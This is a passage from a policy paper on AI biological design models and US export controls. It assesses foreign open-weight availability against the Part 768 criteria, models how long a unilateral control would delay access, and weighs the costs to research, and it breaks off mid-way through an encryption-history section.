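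Twenty-three per cent of 1,196 models is about 275. If even half of those came from outside the United States, foreign groups would have released well over a hundred open-weight models in roughly a year and a half. This rough estimate assumes that foreign groups release weights about as often as American ones. Most of the models will also be narrow tools of little interest to anyone writing export controls. Even so, a licensing officer could clearly conclude that foreign groups release biological models openly.

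Companies' internal work is a large gap in the evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms build for themselves. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that open-source tools, including those from universities, concern her more than company tools, because many of the companies' tools and data are proprietary and so already restricted. A Swiss drug company may well own a better model than any American university, but it does not give outsiders a way around an American control if it never lets them use the model.

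### What the Global Risk Index adds

Counting models gives a minor update to a drug-screening tool the same weight as a model that writes whole genomes. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index in 2025 to separate the tools that matter for security from the rest.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools. They narrowed these to 57 finalists at the frontier of the field, then gave each finalist a single score based on its maturity, its availability and how relevant its capabilities were to misuse.

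RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed Red, the level of highest concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The index does not name the tools, which Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a deliberate choice to avoid giving anyone a list of tools to seek out.

The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. A joint project can count toward several countries, so those 24 may not each have a group that could build such a tool alone. Even so, this spread is hard to reconcile with an American monopoly at the frontier. Manlangit and colleagues report that the United States and the United Kingdom rank first and third in the index's contributor scores. They do not name the second country, though Epoch AI's data suggest it may be China.

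Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the 13 Red tools are open source, which means at least eight. An American export control could do little about these, whoever built them, because they are already published. A new control could directly affect only future tools and any American ones among the five or fewer Red tools that are not fully open.

The ratings show which tools deserve a closer look, which is how Zakaria presents them, but they are limited evidence of quality because they do not measure how Chinese and American tools perform on the same task. Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a list drawn up today could look quite different.

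RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to deal with this. RAND plans to search the web automatically for new tools, use a language model to help with initial screening, and pass the important ones to experts. The assessments are meant to identify where tools that deserve scrutiny cluster, which would help anyone weighing a unilateral control. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the details. RAND's description of the project repeats the ratings from the original index and gives no newer ones.

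### Why so many countries can take part

Biological models are small by the standards of modern AI. Most in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. The largest include Evo 2, an American genome model with 40 billion weights, and a Chinese model from the xTrimo family with 100 billion.

Among biological models whose developers reported enough to allow an estimate, training took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations. A single graphics processor can complete the smallest of these training runs within a day. A run of 10^24 operations costs in the high single-digit millions of dollars and uses about a hundredth of the computation needed to train a frontier chatbot. Training RoseTTAFold, which falls between these extremes, would have cost about $10,000.

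President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold within this range. Developers who used more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences had to report their safety measures to the government, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If cost rises roughly in line with computation, a model at that threshold would cost less than a million dollars to train, which a national laboratory, a mid-sized company or a well-funded university group in any rich country could afford.

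Because the training runs for these biological models are small, American export controls on advanced chips do little to restrict them indirectly. Zakaria argues that developers of biological design tools in general do not need the huge computing facilities that give governments some leverage over chatbots.

The leaders have also not been pulling away by using more computation and data. Villalobos and Atanasov found in 2025 that both grew quickly for biological models from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI's later report suggests this is because progress now seems to depend more on the quantity and quality of data than on computing power.

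Much of that data is public. Of the 1,009 models with information on training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, an international archive of experimentally determined protein structures. Another 93 used UniProt, a catalogue of protein sequences that European and American institutes maintain together, and 69 used ChEMBL, a European database of drug-like molecules. Developers in China can download all three. A large private collection of measurements, by contrast, would give an American developer an advantage over foreign rivals that would be harder to copy than an advantage in computing power.

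### Six leading models

The six models below come from the United States, Britain and China, and InstaDeep, the developer of one of them, has a German owner.

| Model | Developer | Country | First public | Weights in largest version | Release terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | United States | 2025 | 40 billion | Weights, code and training data open |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | United States | 2024 | 98 billion | Small version open for non-commercial use; larger ones through the company's servers |
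| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | United Kingdom (US parent) | 2024 | Under 1 billion | Weights on request, for academic use |
| Nucleotide Transformer | InstaDeep and partners | United Kingdom (German parent) | 2023 | 2.5 billion | Weights open for non-commercial use |
| xTrimoPGLM | BioMap and Tsinghua University | China | 2023 | 100 billion | Weights open in several sizes |
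| Protenix | ByteDance | China | 2024 | Under 1 billion | Weights and code open, including for commercial use |

The six models do different jobs, so no single benchmark would rank them all sensibly. AlphaFold 3 and Protenix predict the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer work on DNA. ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM are protein language models, which learn patterns in amino-acid sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

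Foreign models are strongest at predicting molecular structures. Google DeepMind, which is based in Britain, announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. At the time, it let people use the model through a website and withheld the code and weights. But it published a detailed account of the method, and most of the experimental structures needed for training were already in the Protein Data Bank. Within about a year, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had released an open reproduction called Protenix, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released another called Boltz-1. ByteDance reports that Protenix is nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on standard tests, and other laboratories can download the model to check this self-reported result.

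The episode is about the closest the field has come to testing what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights but publishes the science. Google DeepMind restricted the weights for commercial reasons, but an export control on weights would similarly leave the science available, because the regulations do not cover the fundamental research behind a model. Google DeepMind's head start lasted months. A developer that also withheld its method or trained its model on private data might keep its lead for longer.

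In DNA models, by contrast, the United States seems to lead. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 is 16 times the size of InstaDeep's original Nucleotide Transformer, and it can write new DNA sequences, whereas InstaDeep designed its model mainly to analyse existing ones. A researcher who wanted to generate long stretches of DNA would have had good reason to choose the American model. But the Arc Institute has put Evo 2 online in full, so people abroad can already download it. Foreign competition therefore hardly matters for the current version, though it would for a successor that the Arc Institute had not yet released.

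It is harder to judge who leads in protein language models. The largest versions of ESM3 and the Chinese model xTrimoPGLM are almost the same size, and xTrimoPGLM came out a year earlier. This shows that Chinese developers can train at the largest scale in the field, but not that their model is as useful, because size is a poor guide to quality where data is the main constraint. xTrimoPGLM's release terms are more open than ESM3's.

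### The comparison nobody has published

Models need to be compared on the capability a control targets, and accuracy on a public test of protein structure prediction may be a poor measure of that capability. Two models could score the same on ordinary proteins but differ considerably on the specific task that concerned the government.

Developers seldom test for such differences. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database, about 28, have a reported evaluation of whether they can perform a task relevant to misuse. Chatbots account for 68% of those, so only about nine of the more than 1,100 biological models and research agents have one. Evo 2 is among the few biology-specific models that underwent both this kind of evaluation and a formal risk assessment before release.

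Safety measures also make foreign and American models harder to compare. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 removed certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens from the training data. Such filtering can leave a model strong in general but weak in the area a control would cover. A foreign model that scores lower on ordinary benchmarks might therefore be the closer match to an unfiltered American one. Among entries that are not frontier chatbots, only 1.4% have any documented safeguards, so most foreign models presumably have none.

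There are good reasons not to publish detailed results of this kind, but a government could run the tests in private. Until one does, the evidence supports the broad claim that foreign groups can build good biological models of most types more strongly than the specific claim that a foreign equivalent exists for whatever BIS lists.

### Foreign models on American foundations

Many groups fine-tune an existing model, called a base model, rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on their own data. A laboratory studying heat-resistant enzymes might start from a model trained on millions of proteins of every kind, then train it on a few thousand enzymes whose melting points the laboratory has measured. If most foreign groups depended on American base models, the United States might have more influence than a count of finished models suggests.

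Of the 1,196 models in the database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of another model. ESM-2, a protein language model that the American company Meta released in 2022, is the most common base, with 58 fine-tuned versions. ProtBERT has 15, and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 have seven each.

The last three are European. A group at the Technical University of Munich led the work on ProtBERT, Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 in London, and researchers at the University of Bayreuth made ProtGPT2. Together they are the base for 29 fine-tuned models, half as many as ESM-2. The remaining 166 fine-tuned models use other base models, and 943 entries, nearly four-fifths of the database, are not fine-tuned.

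It is hard to tell how many of the 58 models based on ESM-2 are foreign. If the foreign share were the same as among the protein models that Manlangit and colleagues assigned to countries, about 34 would be foreign. This is a guess, but the number is probably not small, because many groups outside the United States work on proteins.

This kind of dependence gives the United States little leverage over existing work. Anyone can download ESM-2, thousands of people have, and a control that began tomorrow would not stop them using their copies. The United States has more influence over the next generation of models. If American developers produced a much better base model and a licence requirement kept its weights in the country, foreign groups would have to make do with ESM-2, switch to a European or Chinese base model, or train their own. Each option would put them at some disadvantage. The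 existence of ProtBERT and xTrimoPGLM suggests that they could manage, though probably with more difficulty for a small university group than for ByteDance.

### Whether the openness will last

The models described so far are ones that developers chose to release, following their practices in 2024 and 2025. An export control would apply to later models, and those practices may be changing.

*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, reports signs that work in both leading countries, the United States and China, is becoming less open. A November 2025 White House order on AI for science requires strict controls on data access for collaborators outside the federal government, which suggests that even publicly funded American work may not be open. The Chinese technology company Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases in pursuit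 of profit. If other Chinese companies did the same, the foreign supply of new open-weight models would shrink even without an agreement between governments.

NTI also finds that open development is still active, citing Boltz-2, previews of new OpenFold models and RFdiffusion3. All three projects have strong American roots, so if BIS wanted to keep the next generation of biological models scarce, some of the first groups it would have to deal with are in Massachusetts and Washington State. Companies can close their models when that is profitable, but universities build most of the models in Epoch AI's database, and academics have strong professional reasons to keep publishing.

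## Testing biological models against the four criteria

Foreign laboratories publish many biological models, but only some of them would weaken an American control. Under the most detailed test for identifying them, in Part 768, the foreign item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably not have to apply this test to a control aimed at biological weapons, but it has reasoned similarly when not required to. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the since-rescinded rule that created ECCN 4E091, excluded models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS explained that controlling them would be ineffective because copies were already stored around the world and foreign sources offered such models.

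For a file that anyone can copy, some of the criteria become almost trivial, and most of the difficulty moves into comparable quality.

### Available-in-fact: open weights and closed services

BIS assesses availability separately for each destination, but an open-weight model is available to nearly the same degree everywhere. Once a laboratory in Munich posts the weights, users in Brazil, Iran and Ohio can download them the same day. The download page is better evidence of this availability than a sales receipt would be.

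Some developers license their models only for non-commercial use, which rules them out for an Indian drug company that follows licence terms but hardly restrains someone planning a crime. If the control exists to prevent misuse, BIS should count such models as available.

A foreign company that keeps its weights private and answers queries through an API can choose where to sell, check who its customers are and close their accounts. It might adopt the approach in NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) and admit only users it has approved. The model is then available only in the countries, and perhaps only to the people, that the company accepts.

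An API customer can use a model but cannot copy it or run it privately. Whether API access to a foreign model is a fair substitute for the American model depends on what the United States has restricted. The 2025 rule controlled weights but not API access. Under a control like that, foreigners could still query the American model, so only foreign weights would replace what they had lost.

In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department required a licence for access to Anthropic's models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* contrasts this requirement with BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies had relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. A Harvard Law Review essay describes the question of whether remote use is an export as unsettled. BIS has since moved further towards controlling access, at least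 for hardware. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the bureau's November 2026 chip rule treats remote use of controlled computing power as a form of diversion. If BIS also controlled queries to a biological model, a foreign API would become a direct substitute.

Allied controls also affect foreign availability. If Britain adopted a matching control, a closed British model would ordinarily stop counting as available to a "non-controlled" country such as Brazil. A British model already online would still count, because buyers could download it without a licence.

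### Non-US source: foreign models with American ancestors

Suppose a German university fine-tunes Meta's ESM-2 on its own enzyme data and publishes the result. The university qualifies as a non-US source because the definition requires only that the source be outside US jurisdiction. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also tells claimants to describe how much the foreign item depends on US technology and to list any controlled US parts in it.

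It makes sense to ask whether a foreign machine depends on American parts. If a Chinese etching tool needs an American pump, the United States can stop production by withholding the pump. But a German university that already has ESM-2 needs nothing more from Meta. A Chinese or German model fine-tuned from a published American base model should therefore count as foreign, because Washington can no longer cut off its supply by withholding the base model.

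The answer is different if the base model is private. An American company might license unreleased weights to a partner in Basel, who adapts them for drug design. The United States could require a licence for the next version, and perhaps for the partner's model too, since the EAR cover some foreign-made items with controlled American content. It would therefore be odd to count the partner's model as an independent foreign source.

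In 2025, BIS set a limit on how much further training a published model could undergo before it became a new model that could be controlled. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. It was meant for large general models. The biggest biological training runs in Epoch AI's data used about 10^24 operations, so a developer could have used twenty times that much computation to adapt a published biological model without losing the exemption. For biological models, it would make more sense to judge the extra training by what it enables the model to do, though that is harder to measure.

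The same rule extended US jurisdiction to closed weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with US technology, if the training passed the 10^26 threshold. A similar provision for biological models would reduce the foreign supply in law, but not necessarily in practice. A Swiss company that wanted to keep its American business might comply, but a Chinese laboratory could ignore the provision, and many biological models are small enough to train on older chips.

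BIS also suggests that claimants show the foreign manufacturer has no financial or administrative link to an American company. Google DeepMind would fail that test because its parent is American, and the US government could put pressure on the parent. An exporter contesting a control on structure prediction would do better to cite ByteDance's Protenix than AlphaFold 3.

### Sufficient quantity: one copy is enough

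BIS suggests several kinds of evidence of quantity, including foreign inventories, spare factory capacity, monthly production rates and sales over five or six years. These figures matter for etching machines, because a factory that makes ten a year cannot supply an industry that needs hundreds. Model weights can be copied at almost no cost, so one copy can supply everyone. An open-weight model that meets the criterion of being available in fact therefore also meets the criterion of sufficient quantity.

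Under Part 768, BIS measures a "controlled" country's supply against its military needs, but an army that wants a genome-design model needs only one copy, which its staff can duplicate. A small group without government backing has no national needs for BIS to measure. The general definition, which requires enough of the item to make the control "ineffective in achieving its purpose", works better here. If the purpose is to keep a capability from a handful of people, an API that gives that many people access is sufficient, even if it runs on very few servers.

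By the same reasoning, American exports are also riskier. Even where foreign availability exists, an exporter cannot overturn the refusal of a sale that would itself defeat the control. A single shipment of machines would seldom do that, but a single transfer of model weights might, because the recipient could leak them. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2025 that one diversion could let copies spread across the world and give a terrorist group permanent access, and it adopted a presumption of denial for most destinations. A developer of biological models would probably have little chance of overturning a single licence refusal and would have to argue for lifting the whole control.

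### Comparable quality: what an average conceals

Part 768 requires similarity in function, approach and performance, among other attributes, but some of these mean little for a model. Durability is irrelevant because weights do not wear out, and approach matters little because two models built on quite different mathematics can produce equally good protein designs. The catch-all for any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control is more useful. For a biological model, that attribute is the capability that led BIS to control it.

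In 2025 BIS used a much broader comparison, exempting closed models that were no more capable than the best published model according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free to download. That reasoning is persuasive only if the model that scores higher overall is also better at the task for which someone would divert the closed one.

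A made-up example shows how an average can mislead. Suppose evaluators give two models twenty tasks, nineteen on ordinary biology and one that measures the capability the government is worried about. The American model scores 80 on each ordinary task and 90 on the sensitive one, for an average of 80.5. The foreign model scores 82 on each ordinary task and 30 on the sensitive one, for an average of 79.4. The averages differ by only about one point, even though the models are 60 points apart on the task that motivated the control.

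General-purpose models are already this uneven. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped a major coding leaderboard in July 2026, ahead of the leading American models. But in May, US government evaluators had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. In July they judged a third, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model about six months older. A company can use these findings to choose a chatbot, but BIS could not use them to determine how the models compare on a particular biological task.

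Average scores still have some value, though. Pannu and colleagues expect the biological capabilities of concern to advance together to some degree, but note that researchers do not yet know how closely. If they are closely linked, a high general score is decent evidence of a high score on the sensitive task. The link is likely to be weakest when developers trained their models on different data, for instance when one left out pathogen data. Such a gap may also close after release, because others can train an open model further, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in 2024. BIS would have to consider what users could plausibly train the foreign model to do, as well as how it performed at release.

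Direct tests would be better, but they are difficult. To find out whether a newly designed protein or genome works, scientists currently have to make it and test it in a laboratory, which risks an accident if the capability is dangerous. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which would measure a harmless stand-in. A company that brings in experts to evaluate a model may also breach export-control rules, according to an article in Lawfare, because many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals.

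A university claiming foreign availability therefore probably couldn't prove comparable quality by itself. It might have no lawful way to run the decisive test, and the government would have good reasons not to publish its own results. BIS can ask the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department for evidence, so in practice a finding on this criterion would depend on how much work the government was willing to do.

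The Johns Hopkins submission describes the relevant alternatives as models "posing analogous risks", which suggests a better standard than similarity. Under that wording, whether a foreign model counts would depend on whether it gave the same people the same dangerous ability, not on its design or average score.

### Three hypothetical models

Suppose BIS is considering whether to control three American models. The first predicts protein structures. A university has published its weights, and laboratories in China and Germany have published equivalents. The second is a company's unreleased model that has shown a worrying capability in tests, which no foreign model has shown. The third is also unreleased, and its nearest rival belongs to a Chinese company that keeps the weights private and serves only customers in China.

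| Criterion | Published structure model | Unreleased model without a known rival | Unreleased model with a rival served only in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | Yes, almost everywhere | No | In China only |
| Non-US source | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Sufficient quantity | Yes | No | In China only |
| Comparable quality | Yes, at structure prediction | No | Plausible but hard to verify |
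| Verdict | Foreign availability exists | It does not | It exists for China, if quality is comparable, and not elsewhere |

The published structure model is the easy case because its foreign equivalents meet all four criteria and the American weights are outside the EAR anyway. The foreign models would no longer meet the criteria if tests showed that the American model had a capability of concern that the Chinese and German ones lacked, but that finding would matter only for a successor that the university had not yet released.

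The claim fails on comparable quality for the unreleased model with no known rival, because a control would deny foreign users something they could not get elsewhere. An open release abroad of a model with the same capability would reverse this for every country at once, whereas a new foreign factory would need years to build up supply. BIS could reopen the question after such a release.

No foreign model has shown the capability, but that may only be because nobody has tested for it. Developers of biological models rarely report such tests, so BIS would want to test the best foreign open-weight models itself before assuming they lack the capability.

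The China-only rival is made and available in China, where the state could presumably obtain as much access as it wanted. Users in Brazil or Turkey cannot get it. The logic of Part 768 leads to the awkward result that the United States should stop requiring a licence for China but keep requiring one for Brazil.

Part 768 assesses foreign availability country by country. Licensing exports to China on this basis can be reasonable for goods, because extra American machines would add little to what China already has. It would be reckless for model weights, because a recipient in China could post the file online and so supply Brazil and everyone else. BIS would have to treat a licence for one country as a possible release to all of them, and Part 768 makes no real allowance for this.

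The Chinese company could overturn the finding for Brazil by publishing its weights or opening its service to foreigners. It might also do so unintentionally if its checks were so lax that people abroad could easily get accounts, because the criterion concerns availability in fact, not the company's stated policy. The finding for China would reverse if the rival proved much worse at the capability BIS cared about.

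### Does a test for exporters suit a weapon risk?

The foreign-availability procedure grew out of exporters' complaints about lost sales, and some of its assumptions look wrong for a risk that one person could pose. If a foreign competitor can supply most of an army's needs, an American control on the rest hardly matters. A few more machines do not change the balance of power, but a few more people able to make biological weapons might matter a great deal.

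If ten groups wanted a dangerous capability, eight might switch easily to a foreign model while two gave up because it was harder to find or run. An exporter would say the control had failed because most of its targets got what they wanted, but someone worried about pandemics would say it had stopped two groups, either of which might have caused one. On this second view, even a control that most targets get around can be worth having, and BIS should not drop it just because a roughly similar foreign product exists.

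The risk may also be growing. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century, and warns that future design tools could help people create more harmful agents. If that is right, the number of groups that a small obstacle would stop could rise, although better tools might also make the foreign substitutes easier to use.

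The best argument for keeping the test is that the severity of a risk does not make a control effective. If all ten groups would download the foreign model instead, the American control stops none of them. Focusing on the lone user can even weaken the case for unilateral controls, because that user needs only one working copy, which a single foreign open release provides. A state might also need reliable service, updates and support from its supplier.

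Useless controls also do harm. NTI notes that the same tools can guide vaccine development, so a licence requirement can slow defensive work abroad while its intended targets use alternatives. And without some test of effectiveness, officials could justify almost any control by pointing to the worst case. BIS's Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June 2026 control on Anthropic's models had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Under Part 768, by contrast, BIS must seek evidence from the State and Defense Departments and invite them to take part. This procedure is slow, but it does require officials to examine the foreign product.

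Both sides could accept that a control is worth more if it stops more people, and if those people could do more damage. They disagree about how many people would be deterred by having to use a foreign model, which nobody seems to have measured. The number probably depends on how the models differ. It is likely to be close to zero if the foreign model is open, easy to run and equally good at the sensitive task, and in that case the exporters' test gives the right answer. But if the foreign model is closed or clearly worse, an ordinary finding of "comparable quality" could end a control that provides real protection.

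BIS could keep most of the foreign availability test and change two parts. Instead of considering a country's military needs, it could ask whether the people the control targets could get the same capability elsewhere with about the same effort. It could also require stronger evidence before lifting a control on a model that might contribute to a pandemic, such as a direct evaluation of the sensitive capability instead of a general benchmark. The government would have to run that evaluation itself, because a university that had to prove foreign availability alone would almost always fail.

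## What a US-only control could achieve and what it would cost

The third step in the argument against acting alone, that an American licence requirement would barely hinder the people it targets, is true of a model whose equivalent is already online. But if the American model is unreleased and has no known rival, a control could keep the capability out of foreign hands until somebody abroad matched the model and released the result. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and whom it affects, and officials would have to weigh it against the losses to American research and industry.

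Nobody has measured the benefits or harms of a US-only control well. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), Kevin Wolf, who was the assistant secretary responsible for export administration under President Obama, reported that BIS lacks the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly. He wanted Congress to fund an office to study which controls work and which backfire.

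### How long a control might delay access

To estimate roughly how long a US-only control would delay open release, suppose that n foreign laboratories could each build a model comparable to the American one, and that each independently releases its model openly at a rate of r per year. The chance that a given laboratory has released nothing after t years is e^(−rt), so the chance that all n have released nothing is e^(−nrt). The average wait for the first release is 1/(nr) years.

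The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are five such laboratories, three in Australia Group countries and two in China, and r is 0.4, so each would produce a comparable open model once every two and a half years on average. Together they would produce two a year, and the average wait would be six months. If those Australia Group countries adopted the American control, only the Chinese laboratories would remain and the wait would rise to 15 months. If an agreement instead bound only the two Chinese laboratories, the wait would be 10 months.

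| Foreign laboratories still free to release | Combined rate per year | Average wait | Chance of no release within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.0 | 6 months | 14% |
| The two in China | 0.8 | 15 months | 45% |
| The three in Australia Group countries | 1.2 | 10 months | 30% |

The time to the first release varies widely around these averages. If all five laboratories are free to release, the first release has an even chance of coming within about four months.

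Even a six-month delay could be worthwhile, because it would start again with each new American model. People without licences would stay some months behind as long as American laboratories led the field.

The six-month delay is worth more if governments use it to prepare; otherwise, it only postpones the same danger. In August 2026 Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that AI in biology had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, which suggests there is still something to prepare for. One obvious preparation is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that American screening rules do not bind the whole private market. If Congress closed that gap during the delay, people would find it harder to turn the foreign model's designs into anything physical.

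### What the calculation leaves out

The six-month figure assumes that the American developer would otherwise have released its model immediately, but many companies keep their weights private anyway. If the developer had planned to release after a year, there is only a 14% chance that no foreign laboratory would have released a comparable model first, so the American control alone would add less than a month of delay on average. If the three allied laboratories were also bound, the delay would be nearly seven months. Allied participation would add about six months, compared with nine in the immediate-release case, but it would account for almost all of the delay.

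The calculation also assumes that BIS has closed the exclusion for published material, so that the developer cannot simply upload the weights.

A leak has the same effect as a release by another laboratory. If thieves or careless employees put the weights online once every five years on average, the average wait under a US-only control would fall only slightly, from 6 months to 5.5. Leaks would do more to limit an agreement that bound all five foreign laboratories. The average wait would then be five years, whereas without leaks the capability would never become public.

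Real laboratories also differ in ability. Suppose the combined rate is still two a year, but one of the two Chinese laboratories accounts for 1.2 of it and the other four laboratories for 0.2 each. Binding the three allied laboratories would then lengthen the wait only to about 9 months, while binding the two Chinese ones would lengthen it to 20. A government deciding whom to approach first would therefore need to know which laboratories are closest to matching the model, not just how many each country has.

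Laboratories are also not independent of one another. They read the same papers, so several may reproduce a result at about the same time, as ByteDance and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did with AlphaFold 3. If releases are likely to cluster, removing some laboratories adds less delay than the formula gives.

A comparable model may need further training on suitable data before it is usable, which could cost a few thousand dollars for a small model and far more for a large one. People who could not do this training would wait longer than the calculation implies. But the control could also speed up foreign work by leaving customers without a supplier. If it raised r from 0.4 to 0.6, the wait would fall from six months to four.

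### States and small groups

A state weapons programme does not have to wait for an open release, because it can order a domestic laboratory to share a model, train one itself or try to steal one. In the example above, the Chinese government could presumably use a model from either Chinese laboratory before its release. An American control might deprive China of the best version for a while, but it probably would not determine whether a Chinese programme could go ahead.

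A US-only control might do more to slow countries with weaker laboratories. CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) that the State Department has concerns about possible biological weapons capabilities in North Korea and Iran as well as in Russia and China. A North Korean programme may rely more on models that others release, so a delay in getting them could slow it down. CNAS nevertheless thought states were unlikely to mount large biological attacks soon, because the weapons are imprecise and could harm the attacker's own population.

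Small groups are more likely to benefit from open models, so a delay is better aimed at them. According to CNAS, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, with limited success because the weapons are hard to make and handle. If a lack of laboratory skill holds such a group back, taking away a design model will not change much. CNAS judged in August 2024 that AI had so far added only marginally to the risk, but models have improved greatly since then. The RAND team has been studying whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could let people with less expertise use biological tools. If they can, more groups would be able to exploit a released model, and each month of delay would matter more.

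The control would probably most hinder people who have enough skill to use an advanced model but could not build or steal one.

### Whether it matters who the supplier is

Some people would want the United States to withhold a dangerous model even if a foreign one were about to appear, because they hold a government responsible for what it allows its own companies to supply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives this view some legal support. Its member states promise not to assist any state in making or acquiring biological weapons, and the treaty makes no exception for help that is available elsewhere.

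The usual objection to a US-only control is that keeping American suppliers from contributing to an attack does not protect the victims if the attackers can get the same capability from a Chinese server a week later. US rules also already forbid exports that the exporter knows are meant for weapons work, so adding a model to the control list would mainly help where the exporter does not know what the recipient intends. Exporters lack that knowledge about nearly everyone who downloads a file, so listing would add non-trivial protection against small groups, but less against a known state programme.

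### A rule to offer other governments

American diplomats could also use a domestic control as a template for foreign ones. ECRA directs the President to seek foreign controls consistent with American ones, which is easier with a text to circulate. For a related measure, safety audits of large AI models, the Belfer Center likewise recommends that the United States establish its own safeguards first and then pursue treaties and shared technical standards.

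The United States can propose the wording of a control without enforcing it alone. BIS published its proposal for the DNA-synthesis software now in ECCN 2D352 before the Australia Group agreed to the control, and added the final entry to its control list only after the group had agreed.

Wolf thinks allies will join a control only if they believe it serves their own security, and that none will join just to help American industry. That case is easier to make for biological weapons than for semiconductors, because preventing the spread of such weapons is a traditional purpose of export controls. It might get harder to make with time, though. A British or Swiss developer that had spent two years serving customers American developers had to turn away would stand to lose that business if its government joined, and would complain to its government.

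### Users and researchers who go elsewhere

Wolf accepts that US-only controls are sometimes warranted, but he objects that they eventually stop working and start to harm the country that imposed them. How quickly this happens depends on the technology. The controls give both American companies and their foreign competitors a reason to develop the product outside the United States, without American content.

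A drug company in Basel might want to license an American company's unreleased model to design antibodies. If the export licence takes months, the drug company may choose a British or Chinese model instead, and its staff will build their software around that. The American developer would then lose a customer, and probably some data and feedback, even though the drug company was never a target of the control. A terrorist group would not have sought a contract with the developer even without the control.

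The best answer to this objection is to keep the control narrow. Most biological models pose little risk, and BIS could exempt trusted buyers in allied countries. A rule that covered only a handful of models would cost the industry little, though the cost could be high for a start-up whose only product was one of them.

Researchers might also move the work abroad, since many teams already work across borders. A team split between Boston and Zurich could respond to an American control by training its next model in Zurich and keeping the weights there. The United States would then have less power over the team's work than before, and American officials might not hear about a worrying capability until the team published. A badly designed control could therefore be worse than none, at least for collaborations that can move easily. A company that depends on American investors and private American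 data is less likely to leave.

A US-only control could also make safety testing harder. Bloomfield and colleagues write that American AI companies with foreign biosecurity evaluators must delay a release to obtain licences, restrict the testing to Americans, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These problems come from existing controls on information about pathogens and toxins. A new control on model weights could add to them, because a foreign evaluator who examined the weights directly would need permission for those too.

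A licence exception could largely avoid this problem. Bloomfield and colleagues propose one for approved organisations that test models with foreign specialists, subject to screening and record-keeping. BIS could include a similar exception in a new entry from the start.

### Influence over safeguards

When an American company runs a model on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. If a control drives foreign users to an open-weight model from another country, nobody can supervise them in these ways.

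This objection is serious for small groups, because monitoring might catch someone whom a licence requirement would only send elsewhere. It matters less for states, which can avoid a monitored service if they have their own model.

BIS could address much of the objection by controlling model weights but not supervised access. The potential loss of influence is also easy to exaggerate, because few biological models have any documented safeguards and developers can't monitor how people use weights once they are published. The objection will be stronger if developers start to keep their most capable models on their own servers and admit only vetted users.

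### Encryption in the 1990s

The best-known American attempt to control widely available software unilaterally concerned encryption. Until 1996 the government treated most encryption software as a munition. From 1992 companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily if the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, was no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer network to try them all. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, offered 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

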